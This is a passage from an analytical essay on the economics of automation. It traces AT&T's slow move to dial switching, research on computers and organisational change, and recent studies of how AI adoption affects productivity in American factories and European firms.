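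Automation also forced AT&T to change its cost accounting, because operators' wages had varied with the number of calls, while the cost of equipment was fixed. It needed regulators' approval to change its prices. Customers had to learn how to dial, with instruction from newspapers, radio announcements, films and demonstrations, and some objected to doing the operator's work. In 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution demanding its old telephones back. The banker J. P. Morgan refused to dial, so the New York Telephone Company laid a special manual line to his office.

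AT&T eventually made all this routine. A local company planned for two or three years, handed out telephones and directories, and trained its customers. Then, usually at midnight on a Saturday, technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires to the switchboard and connect them to the machine.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T had difficulty automating switching because it was linked to the rest of the business. It may also have been difficult because each operator did several jobs, so AT&T could not automate switching without also dealing with billing and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross reject this explanation because exchanges did manage to hand the leftover duties to other staff. The difference between the two explanations seems fairly small, since billing depended on switching partly because the same operator did both.

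### A model of a task connected to all the others

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task "integral" if it enters into every other activity of the firm. In their model, a firm carries out n activities, each of which needs a task of its own and the integral task. The firm can do each task by hand or by machine. Automating a task costs a fixed sum θ and takes α/2 off the cost of any activity that uses it. There is a further saving, β, if an activity's own task and the integral task use the same method. The cost of activity i, per unit of output, is

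g(i) = 1 − (α/2)(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·[γ₀ = γᵢ]

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if not, γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task, and the square bracket is 1 if the two methods match and 0 if they differ. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the costs are:

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 0 |
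| Only the integral task | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | θ |
| Every task | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 | (n + 1)θ |

If this firm automates only its switchboard, its costs rise from 0.85 to 0.90, so it would lose money even if the machine were free. Costs rise in this way whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything cuts the cost to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for n + 1 changes instead of one, which is worthwhile only if it sells enough or the machines save enough. The model therefore predicts that the firm will wait a long time, then make many changes at once when the market has grown or the technology has improved. The two departments that each tested one change and sensibly rejected it had the same problem, but here it involves many more departments.

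The model fits AT&T only loosely. When exchanges automated switching, they reorganised billing and directory enquiries instead of automating them, and gave much of that work to clerks. No one has measured β either, so the model explains how a need for fit could have held AT&T back but does not show that it did.

### Staff before and after conversion

Some of the changes show up in the census. To date each city's conversion, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers had to tell readers when to start dialling. They used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone staff in 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. They allowed for differing trends between states and between larger and smaller cities. The percentages below are converted from their logarithmic estimates.

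| Telephone workers | Change after conversion |
|---|---|
| Operators (women) | −36% |
| Clerks (women) | +11% |
| Electricians (men) | −10% |
| Electrical engineers (men) | +14% |
| Mechanics (men) | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All workers | −23% |

Most of the smaller occupations had very few people in a typical city, so their percentages are rough. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, which is more than their estimate of −0.443 implies. Their separate labour-market study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), reports a fall of 50–80% among operators aged 16 to 25. Exchanges still needed people for long-distance calls and enquiries, and those who stayed were older on average, perhaps because the remaining work was harder. Nationally, growth in telephone use more than made up for the lost jobs for some time. Price gives about 178,000 operators in 1920 and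 342,000 at mid-century.

The shift from electricians to engineers and from operators to clerks suggests that the exchanges reorganised their work as well as reducing it. The shift is weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay. Any new machine needs mechanics, and an office that loses a third of its operators will have fewer workers per manager even if it changes nothing else. A proper test of complementarity would also need cities that installed the switch without the other changes, but there were none, because customers could not use the switch without a dial.

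Feigenbaum and Gross describe the effect of conversion on AT&T's productivity as low. The company's main aim was to keep growing without being overwhelmed by its switchboards, and it seems to have succeeded. In the 2022 draft, they estimate that over ten years conversion increased the number of residential telephones in the average city studied by more than 50% of the 1919 total. These cities had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, although AT&T may have chosen places where it expected growth.

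### Why the last exchanges waited until the 1970s

By the 1920s AT&T had a working machine and a tested way to introduce it, but the conversions took another half-century. City size explains much more of that delay than the Depression and wartime limits on copper, which slowed the conversions but did not last long enough to account for it. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample in 1910, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% for the rest.

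Feigenbaum and Gross explain this with the number of possible pairs of subscribers. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of pairs, so does the saving from automating it. If a machine saved a fifth of a cent a year for each pair, it would save $99,990 a year in an exchange with 10,000 subscribers, but only $9.90 in one with 100. The smaller exchange would need less equipment, but not 10,100 times less. As the machines improved, conversion began to pay in smaller and smaller places, of which there were many. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants when its exchange was converted.

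The 1916 accounts suggest that the true saving grew much less steeply than this. The argument does not depend on the exact curve, because part of the cost of a conversion is fixed and a large exchange can spread that part over more customers. If the argument is right, most of the delay between 1919 and 1978 had little to do with how well AT&T was organised. A company can be fully prepared to automate and still correctly decide that a particular site isn't worth converting. Likewise, slow adoption of AI in a small branch office would not by itself be evidence of poor records or old software.

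Small companies automated first, which this explanation does not easily account for. The first commercial automatic exchange opened in 1892 in La Porte, Indiana. By 1915, according to purplemotes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology*, independent companies had about 400,000 automatic lines and AT&T had none. Most of the independents that automated served small towns and rural areas. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that such places could not easily staff a switchboard day and night, so automatic exchanges gave them a service they had lacked. The historian Milton Mueller, whom Price interviewed, points out that unit costs rose with the size of the network even with automatic equipment, so the early machines may have suited small networks best. The independents were also young, and some probably had fewer old telephones, directories and habits to replace. That would support the organisational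 explanation, but we have no direct evidence of it.

Later statistics suggest that automation depended more on the size of the exchange than on the size of the company that owned it. In 1936 automatic exchanges served about 5,900 telephones on average, more than twice as many as manual ones. But in 1939, among companies with more than 1,000 telephones and at least some automatic switching, larger companies had not automated a significantly larger share of their lines. This would make sense if the investment had to pay for itself at each exchange.

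Besides scale and organisation, wages and investment decisions may also explain when AT&T automated. Price thinks the sharp rise in wages during and after the First World War was probably the main reason AT&T changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert any sooner, which counts against local labour shortages as the cause. But a comparison between cities cannot detect a rise in wages that affected all of them, so higher wages may well explain why AT&T began when it did. Lipartito's *Component innovation* (1994) puts more weight on the companies' own decisions about where to invest. On this view, the early delay was partly a choice. AT&T's managers saw the operator's personal attention as part of the service they sold, and they did not want customers to do the work themselves.

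### Did monopoly slow AT&T down?

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged AT&T to automate, even though the company faced little competition for most of this period and had its return on capital limited by regulators, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. AT&T could use its spending on equipment to justify higher prices, and newspapers often reported a rate increase when a city switched to dial. And if regulators fixed the profit margin, AT&T could earn more only by growing, which the switchboards made difficult.

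They add that other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. This is good evidence that American regulation did not cause the delay. It does not rule out monopoly as a cause, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

Lack of competition can't explain why AT&T started automating so late. After its original patents expired in 1894, thousands of competitors entered the market, and by 1907 its share of American telephones had fallen to 51%. Yet AT&T began automating only after a 1913 settlement with the government had effectively made it a regulated monopoly. Lack of competition may have slowed the conversions that followed, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt even this, since competitors would have divided the customers and left each company with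 less output over which to spread the cost of automating. They cite research on cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns where they had more competition.

### Technologies that spread without reorganisation

Many important technologies needed no such upheaval, so there is no general law that a new technology pays only after reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross themselves give several examples. American farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, without changing much else about how they farmed. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century with no great change in medical practice. Automatic washing machines replaced washing by hand without requiring other changes in the household.

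Barcode scanners were more like the telephone switch, because a shop also needed computer systems, inventory software and trained staff, and its suppliers had to print the codes on their packaging. When the US tax authority began to process returns by computer in the 1960s, it introduced a new system of taxpayer numbers, moved work from branches to central offices and reviewed its whole organisation.

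On this account, the key factor is how many other tasks depend on the one being automated. This is hard to know in advance, though it is easy to call a task integral once its automation has taken decades. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for bottlenecks, which is useful but does not measure how many tasks depend on the automated one.

### How better predictions can disturb other tasks

AI can upset connected tasks in a way that the telephone switch did not. A switch does the same thing every time, whereas AI is useful largely because it recommends different things in different cases. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, build a model around this difference. One of their examples is a retailer that must decide what to recommend to a customer and what to stock.

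Without AI, the retailer recommends its bestseller to everyone. This is often the wrong product for the customer, but the stock manager can predict it and always has it ready. With AI, the recommendation is always right but varies by customer. If the stock manager cannot see the recommendations, the best policy is still to stock the bestseller, which now often differs from the product recommended.

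The damage depends on how modular the firm is, meaning how far one decision can succeed when the other fails. In a fully modular firm, a good recommendation is worth something by itself, and so is having the recommended product in stock. In a fully integrated firm, neither is worth anything without the other, but together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values in a modular firm. A modular firm gives up this extra value, called synergy.

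Suppose that the bestseller is right for half of the customers. In the modular firm, a right recommendation is worth 6 and matching stock is worth 2. In the integrated firm, the two together are worth 10. A message that tells the stock manager about an unusual recommendation costs 1, and the firm needs one for half of its customers. The average value per customer is then:

| | Modular firm | Integrated firm |
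|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 × ½ + 2 = 5 | 10 × ½ = 5 |
| AI without messages | 6 + 2 × ½ = 7 | 10 × ½ = 5 |
| AI with messages | 6 + 2 − ½ = 7.5 | 10 − ½ = 9.5 |

AI alone raises the modular firm's value from 5 to 7 but does nothing for the integrated firm, because its stock never matches the better recommendations. Once the stock manager receives messages about what is being recommended, the integrated firm becomes more valuable than the modular one. Without AI, the messages would be worthless because the recommendation would always be the bestseller.

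AI can still make a modular firm worse off. If matching stock were worth 6 and a right recommendation only 2, AI without messages would lower the modular firm's value from 7 to 5, even though the AI's predictions were perfect. That firm would be better off not using the AI until it can coordinate the two decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues use Amazon's online shop as an example of a modular business. A customer may well buy a recommended product that is in stock even if it is not ideal. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and sends them to customers, is closer to the integrated case, because a garment that is well stocked earns nothing if the customer sends it back. The Book of the Month Club, launched in 1926, could combine its recommendations and shipping without any AI, since it sent every subscriber the same book.

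The model is theoretical and doesn't show how real firms perform. It assumes that the AI makes no mistakes and that everyone in the firm wants the same thing, which was not true of the doctors and administrators in the hospital example. The most important assumption is probably the cost of a message. At a cost of 1, coordination raises the integrated firm's value by 4.5, but at a cost of 10 or more, coordination would not be worthwhile. Messages may cost almost nothing for a retailer whose stock system can already read the AI's recommendations, but the same AI may not be worth using if staff have to copy each recommendation from one screen to another.

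## Computers and company organisation in the 1990s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed several explanations, one of which was that computers were still a small share of the economy's capital.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites estimates that growth in American output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006. In Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. Europe's computer makers did about as well as America's. The difference was in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, so perhaps American firms were organised to use them better.

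In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2004) found that computers contributed to productivity growth at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994, with higher returns than standard accounting would predict. According to Bloom and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the higher returns to "organizational capital", meaning investments in new ways of working that firms had made alongside the computers.

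Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested this idea with data on American firms. They measured organisation with six survey questions: three about teamwork, two about whether workers decided the pace and methods of their work, and one about employee involvement. They found that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services were complements. Firms that adopted these changes also tended to use more skilled labour.

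The example of American banks in the 1980s, which Bloom and colleagues take from earlier research, shows why new computers and changes in company organisation might go together. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, and personal computers let staff on the bank floor sell mortgages and insurance directly, which had mainly been the branch manager's job. Regional managers could monitor branches from a distance, so banks needed fewer managers in each branch. A bank that bought the computers but still sent every loan to the branch manager would have missed much of the benefit.

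### Two tests, and how good management can fool both

Bresnahan and colleagues used what are now the two usual tests for complementarity. The adoption test is whether firms with one practice are more likely to have the other, as they should be if each makes the other more valuable. The output test is whether computers add more output in firms that have reorganised than in other firms.

Bloom and colleagues point out that the tests rely on different conditions. If every firm bought exactly the computers that suited its organisation, the adoption test would work well but the output test would fail, because firms with the same organisation would have the same computers, leaving nothing to compare. The output test works only if some firms have too many or too few computers for the way they work, either by mistake or because change is expensive.

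Good management that researchers cannot observe can produce a positive result on both tests even when the practices have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that computers add 2 to a firm's output and decentralised work adds 3, whether or not the firm has the other. Suppose also that excellent managers, who would add 6 at any firm, always adopt both practices, while ordinary managers adopt one or neither. The average outputs are then:

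| | Centralised work | Decentralised work |
|---|---|---|
| Without computers | 100 | 103 |
| With computers | 102 | 105 + 6 = 111 |

Computers seem to add 8 in decentralised firms and only 2 in centralised ones, so the output test wrongly indicates complementarity. The adoption test does too, because the excellent managers have adopted both practices. Bias can also make complementarity look weaker than it is. A firm may adopt only one practice because that practice suits it unusually well, which makes the practice look better on its own than it would be in other firms.

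### British workplaces with American owners

Bloom and colleagues looked for a case in which management changed while the workplace stayed the same. American multinationals own many businesses in Britain. If they bring their management with them, their British workplaces should get more from computers than those of other multinationals, even though both operate under the same laws.

They used official British data on more than 11,000 establishments (individual workplaces such as shops, offices and factories) from 1995 to 2003, leaving out finance. Their model is a standard equation for output per worker with one addition. If C/L is the value of computer equipment per worker and O is a score for the firm's organisation, the part that concerns computers is

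ln(Q/L) = … + (α + σO) · ln(C/L) + …

where Q is output and L is the number of workers. The term in brackets is the elasticity, the percentage by which output per worker rises when computer equipment per worker rises by 1%. Computers and organisation are complements if σ is greater than zero. The British data had no score for organisation, so Bloom and colleagues compared the elasticity under different owners instead.

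In industries that used computers intensively, the elasticity was about 0.049 for American-owned establishments and 0.012 for all others. With twice the computer equipment, output per worker would be about 3.5% higher under American owners and 0.9% higher under others. (The published figures, 4.9% and 1.2%, use an approximation that overstates the effect of so large a change.) American owners had no such advantage in other industries, or with other equipment and materials, which suggests that they were not simply better at everything.

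But American companies might just have bought the British workplaces that already used computers well. To check, Bloom and colleagues looked at establishments in computer-intensive industries that changed owner during the period. They compared the three years before the takeover with the three years after it, leaving out the year of the takeover itself. Adding up their estimates gives these elasticities:

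| New owner | Before takeover | After takeover |
|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| Other multinational | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| British firm | 0.094 | 0.029 |

Before the takeover, the establishments that Americans later bought got no more from their computers than the others did, and possibly less. Afterwards they got more, although the advantage was small and statistically insignificant in the first year and became clear only in the second and third, as one would expect if the new owners needed time to reorganise.

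This is a good design, but the evidence from it is fairly weak. Only 261 observations come from before a takeover, against 1,006 from after. Many of the takeovers came early in the period, so the two columns do not cover the same set of establishments. If American ownership made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between American and other multinational owners after takeover almost one time in ten. The same is true of the change in the American advantage from before takeover to after. The elasticity also fell more under British buyers than it rose under American ones. That fall is more likely to come from unreliable early estimates than from British buyers making computers much less useful.

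The American advantage can't come from being located in the United States, and the takeovers show no sign that Americans picked establishments that were already good with computers, though they may have picked ones with more room to improve. The takeovers also can't show what the new owners changed, since an American parent may bring better software, suppliers and brands as well as new management. But the American advantage remained when Bloom and colleagues allowed for software spending and, in a smaller sample, for the parent company's size.

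### Hiring, pay and promotion

Bloom and colleagues used a separate survey of management to find out what American owners did differently. In 2006, interviewers telephoned thousands of firms and asked managers open questions, such as how the firm promoted employees. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 without telling the managers that their answers were being scored. Bloom and colleagues could match 720 firms in seven European countries to data on computers and company accounts from 1999 to 2006.

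Bloom and colleagues focused on four of the 18 questions, which covered what they call "people management", meaning hiring, rewards, promotions and how firms dealt with poor performers. American multinationals in Europe scored higher than those from other countries, and computers raised sales per employee more at firms with higher scores. Once the analysis allowed for this, the extra return to computers under American ownership fell from 0.179 to 0.078 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people management accounts for most of the American advantage in returns to computers.

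That seems plausible, but the estimate of 0.078 is above zero and too imprecise to show that nothing else mattered. The survey also scored each firm only once, near the end of the period, so it could not show whether returns to computers rose after a firm changed its practices. When Bloom and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, the link between people management and returns to computers remained but was statistically weaker. Allowing for the share of employees with degrees weakened it further without removing it. The other parts of the survey, on shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring, showed no significant link with returns to computers.

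These results are about people, whereas the conditions in the insurance example were mostly about software and data. Bloom and colleagues' results held when they accounted for whether firms used databases or enterprise resource planning software, which runs orders, stock and accounts from shared records. But a firm can own such software and still have customer records that do not match. The study is therefore good evidence that organisation matters, but it provides much less evidence about data alignment.

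Bloom and colleagues also estimate that better use of computers could explain about half of America's lead over Europe in productivity growth from 1995 to 2004. Computer equipment per hour worked was growing by about 22% a year. Multiplying this by the extra American elasticity of 0.037 gives 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year in computer-intensive industries. These industries employed about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy would be 0.4 points, against an actual gap of at least 0.8. This rough calculation assumes that what held for American-owned workplaces in Britain also held for firms in the United States.

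### When two out of three changes are not enough

Some investments may need more than one complement. Suppose an insurer wants to pay its clerks a bonus for settling claims correctly. It needs software to record who handled each claim, and someone to analyse the records to work out who settled them correctly. If the insurer had the software and the analysis but paid no bonus, the clerks might have little reason to change how they work.

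Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, used 11 years of data from 189 firms to study a combination of three practices: software for managing personnel, pay linked to performance, and "HR analytics" (monitoring employees' performance and giving them feedback). Firms that already had the other two practices were the most likely to adopt the software. Firms with all three were much more productive, by as much as 16% according to a press release from NYU Stern, the business school where Aral worked. The software helped less when firms adopted it alone, and the benefit of having all three was disproportionately larger than that of any two.

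Aral and colleagues also found that productivity rose when firms started using the software, sometimes years after they bought it. If firms had bought the software because success let them afford it, their productivity would probably have been rising already at the time of purchase, so it is unlikely that success led to the software. Firms may still have introduced other improvements at the same time, since a company that spends years preparing a new system may well prepare other reforms with it.

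Performance pay might help by making employees work harder or by attracting better ones. *Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (2009), an earlier version of the research, found that attracting better employees explained all of the complementarity. If so, some of the gain may have come at the expense of other employers, because firms cannot all hire the best people.

Not all studies of firms found that computers and organisational redesign complemented each other. In *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman followed a large, nationally representative sample of workplaces and corrected for lasting, unobserved differences between them. Computers brought large returns, but computers and redesign could be either complements or substitutes, and the gains from redesign depended on the industry. They caution that they may have captured only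 short-run effects. Still, their results are a reason not to generalise from samples of large firms, which may have more to gain from reorganising than small workplaces do.

### Did computers pay off in manufacturing?

A more basic objection is that heavy use of computers may not have raised productivity for long. In *Return of the Solow Paradox*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) examined whether output per worker grew faster in American manufacturing industries that put a larger share of their investment into computers. They used data on 387 industries from 1980 to 2009.

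When computer makers are included, an industry one standard deviation above the average in computer investment gained roughly an extra 10% in output per worker each decade. Computer makers accounted for almost all of this advantage. In the 359 industries that did not make computers, it peaked at a few per cent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009.

Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a different measure, the use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. Productivity did grow faster in the industries that used these technologies more during the 1980s and 1990s, with little further gain after 1999. However, output in these industries fell relative to others during the 1990s, and employment fell even more. If an industry's output drops by 10% and its workforce by 15%, output per worker rises by about 6%, but one would expect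 output to grow if computers were making production cheaper.

Acemoglu and colleagues considered whether official price statistics missed improvements in quality, which would make real output look too low, but the value of sales at current prices fell as well. Foreign competition could also have shrunk these industries for reasons unrelated to computers. They acknowledge that computers may have transformed other parts of the economy, or spread so widely that even industries with low computer investment benefited.

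A delay caused by restructuring does not explain the manufacturing data very well. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, writing about a more recent version of Solow's paradox, argue that we should expect weak productivity figures while an economy restructures around a new technology, which would mean that such findings come too early. But a delay of this kind should end with a lasting gain. In the manufacturing data, which cover 29 years, the small advantage appeared in the 1990s and then faded.

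Acemoglu and colleagues compared whole industries, while Bloom and colleagues compared establishments within the same industry and found the American advantage largely in services. If two of ten equal-sized firms have reorganised and gain 10% from computers, and the other eight gain nothing, the industry's average gain is only 2%. Some firms can therefore gain a lot from computers while their industry gains little on average. But one could explain away almost any disappointing average this way. To test this explanation in manufacturing, researchers would need to know which firms had reorganised, and the industry data Acemoglu and colleagues used don't measure how firms were organised.

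## AI in American factories and European firms, 2017 to 2024

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether AI raises productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that factories using more AI were less productive than otherwise similar ones. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised output per worker in European firms by about 4%. Both studies used figures on sales, staff and assets, whereas the surveys in which most executives reported no effect relied on the executives' own judgement. Both also examined which other investments and practices are associated with better results.

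### Which factories used AI

McElheran and colleagues helped the US Census Bureau design a compulsory survey of factory managers for 2021. They analysed answers from about 28,500 plants, weighted to represent the country's roughly 300,000. A system counted as AI if it learned from its surroundings and then made predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a camera that learns to spot faulty parts. Some AI was in use at 22.8% of plants, and on average it covered about 8% of production. These were older kinds of AI, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

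Three-quarters of plants used no AI, but 91% kept at least some information in digital form, so a lack of digital records can hardly be the main reason. The kind of technology mattered more. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that AI use was associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not with older on-site computers. Predictive analytics here means forecasts from statistical models or fixed rules that do not learn by themselves. A plant one standard deviation above average in its use of these forecasts was 0.39 standard deviations above average in its use of AI. The link with cloud computing was much weaker. Spending twice as much on it was associated with less than 0.01 standard deviations more AI use.

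Plants that closely tracked targets and performance indicators also used slightly more AI, while those that tied pay and promotion to performance used slightly less. This kind of people management may not help with AI even though it helped with computers. Bloom and colleagues had found higher returns from computers in firms where it was strong, but they did not measure adoption.

When asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% of managers named its cost, 28% saw no use for it and 12% lacked expertise. McElheran and colleagues argue that organisational readiness is a key barrier, because a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. The managers' answers give this only limited support, since those reported do not include poor data or old software. However, a manager who would have to replace an old system before using AI might well have answered "cost".

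### From 10% higher to 1.3% lower

In a simple comparison, factories that used more AI produced more. This advantage disappeared as McElheran and colleagues accounted for other differences between the factories. The table gives the difference in value added associated with a one standard deviation increase in AI use, converted from their logarithmic estimates.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in value added |
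|---|---|
| Other kinds of data analysis | +10.2% |
| Also computers and cloud spending | +8.1% |
| Also size, industry, energy use and membership of a larger firm | +0.6% |
| Also management, education, unions, type and age of plant | −0.3% |
| Also buildings and equipment | −1.3% |

Most of the apparent advantage came from size, since large factories use more AI and also produce more. The last row gives the study's main simple estimate, a 1.33% loss in total factor productivity. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 3%.

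McElheran and colleagues found a similar result in a second dataset, which followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. They compared each firm with itself over time to remove the effect of any advantage that stayed constant, and they assumed that no firm used AI in 2012. After accounting for changes in staff and equipment, value added fell by about 1.9% for each standard deviation increase in a firm's AI adoption by 2017.

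### Why another estimate gives a loss of 44%

Well-run factories may adopt more AI, so McElheran and colleagues also tried the kind of test that Athey and Stern call for. They used managers' answers about barriers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects productivity only through adoption. Plants whose managers did not cite a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used 0.0827 standard deviations more AI than plants whose managers did. The first group also had about 6% lower value added for a given number of workers (0.0639 lower in logarithms).

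If the answer about expertise has no other connection with productivity, AI must have caused the whole gap. The effect of one standard deviation of AI is then the gap in productivity divided by the gap in AI use:

−0.0639 / 0.0827 = −0.77

This converts to a fall of 54% in labour productivity. When McElheran and colleagues also allowed for equipment, the estimate was −0.587, a fall of 44% in total factor productivity. (MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives a loss of around 60 percentage points, perhaps because someone read the logarithm as a percentage.)

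The estimated 44% productivity loss from adopting AI applies to marginal adopters, not to a typical factory. Marginal adopters are plants that use AI if they have the expertise and otherwise do not. McElheran and colleagues estimate that they were about 3% of plants. The method can't measure the effect on plants that would hire experts in order to use AI, or on plants that would not use it even if they had experts, because expertise does not change whether these plants use AI.

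Marginal adopters were 42% more likely than the average plant to belong to a firm with several plants, and 23% more likely to spend more than the median on cloud computing. But they were 60% less likely to be highly digitised. McElheran and colleagues suggest that these plants had too little data, or data of too poor quality, to train AI well. That would fit the idea that firms need digital records first, but the figures only describe the plants that lost most. The paper does not compare the effect of AI in highly digitised plants with its effect in the rest, which would be a direct test.

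The instrument could also fail. The shares of managers giving each answer add up to almost exactly 100%, so each manager apparently named one main barrier. If so, most of the plants that "did not lack expertise" had managers who complained about cost or saw no use for AI. A factory that is short of money may be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. Any such difference would count as an effect of AI, and dividing by 0.0827 would make it twelve times as large.

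McElheran and colleagues expect any bias to run the other way. They argue that plants with AI experts should be better run than others, yet these plants were less productive. They also looked at workshops that make varied products to order and at firms with a single plant, two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use. If the instrument is sound, the answer about expertise should not predict productivity in these groups either, and it did not. But both estimates are imprecise and neither rules out a gap as large as the 6% in the full sample, so the direction of the result seems more believable than its size.

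Plants committed to using AI may have had different results. When McElheran and colleagues used plants' reports that they already used AI widely as the instrumental variable, they found a gain of about 7%, which could be due to chance.

### Unmeasured investment or real disruption?

The productivity J-curve is one explanation of why a useful technology might at first seem to lower productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute the early fall mainly to measurement problems, because firms that adopt a new technology also invest in things that accounts rarely record, such as new procedures, training and better data.

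Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 1,000 claims a day. For a year, ten of them match the customer numbers in its claims and policy systems, while the other 90 settle 900 claims a day. Output per clerk falls from 10 to 9, although everyone is working as hard as before, because the matched records are an asset but do not count as output. In the second year, all 100 clerks return to claims and, with AI and the matched records, settle 1,150 a day, or 11.5 per clerk. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the records contribute to output as a machine would but do not count as capital.

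The fall could also be real. Perhaps all 100 clerks stay on claims, but the AI makes mistakes, staff run the old system alongside the new one, and the insurer again settles only 900. This time it has no new asset to show for the lost output. Value added looks the same in both cases, so McElheran and colleagues looked for other signs of disruption. They used the same instrument to estimate the effects of one standard deviation more AI:

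| | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unfinished goods in the factory | $2.9 million more |
| Industrial robots | 51% more |
| Employees | 43% fewer |

The stock of unfinished goods is the best evidence. Many American factories keep this stock small so that problems show up quickly. A build-up suggests that the steps no longer fit together, as when claims waited for the supervisor after the insurer sped up assessment. Robots and staff cuts show that plants changed how they made things, but a successful reorganisation could involve both. All three figures apply only to marginal adopters and depend on the same doubtful instrument. They also do not rule out unmeasured investment, since a factory can lose output to confusion while its staff build something useful.

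### Recovery, age and abandoned practices

A J-curve requires productivity to rise after its initial fall. Among firms that survived until 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 saw employment grow by an extra 0.8% over the four years, revenue by 0.5% and revenue per worker by 0.3%. At face value, the gain in revenue per worker made up less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 1.9% of value added, though these are different measures of productivity. The data therefore show a fall and the beginning of a recovery, but not yet a rise above the starting level. Even this recovery may be overstated, because the data exclude firms that AI had helped put out of business.

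Some economists think the American economy as a whole has now reached the rising part of the curve. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by aleximas, reports that Brynjolfsson and the economist Jason Furman both see an effect of AI in national productivity figures. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, calls this the "harvest phase". Both articles cover more recent years and newer AI than the factory data.

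Older firms did much worse than young ones. McElheran and colleagues estimated how the effect of AI changes with the logarithm of a firm's age, and their formulas give these results for one standard deviation more AI:

| Age of firm | Change in value added, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

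By the first formula, AI helped firms younger than about 13 years and harmed older ones. Older firms are more likely to depend on legacy systems, and if that explains the harm, it would support the case for investing in software earlier. But older firms also have more established routines, and McElheran and colleagues found evidence that these mattered.

Among plants at least 25 years old, those that used more AI used structured management practices much less. The difference was largest for simple practices. Fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures, and fewer knew the production targets. Factories can share this information on a whiteboard, and doing so lets managers learn from the people on the line. McElheran and colleagues think AI displaced this older way of gathering knowledge before the plants had anything as good to replace it. They inferred this by comparing plants in one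 survey, with the same instrument as before, so they did not observe any plant dropping these practices.

McElheran and colleagues estimated the productivity lost by abandoning these practices using a figure from a field experiment on management in Indian factories. By that figure, abandoning them would have lowered productivity by 32%. Old plants lost 68% in total, so the researchers conclude that the abandoned practices explain about half of the loss. But percentage losses compound, so after a 32% fall, productivity must fall by a further 53% to produce a total loss of 68%. Measured in logarithms, which can be added, the abandoned practices explain only about a third of the loss. McElheran gave MIT Sloan the same share for an earlier version of the study.

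McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms which have already gone digital "have a much easier ride". But old plants had already invested in a good way of working that did not depend on software, and such an investment can make AI harder to introduce if AI disrupts it. On the evidence from these plants, an old factory should keep its performance reviews going while it installs the new system.

### A 4% gain in Europe

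Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the European Investment Bank (EIB) matched the EIB's annual firm survey from 2019 to 2024 to company accounts. Each year the survey covers about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, across most industries outside finance.

European firms that used AI had about 16% higher sales per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. When Aldasoro and colleagues also allowed for investment, profits, debts and total assets, the difference shrank to 2.8%. As in the American factories, most of the initial difference came from other differences between users and non-users.

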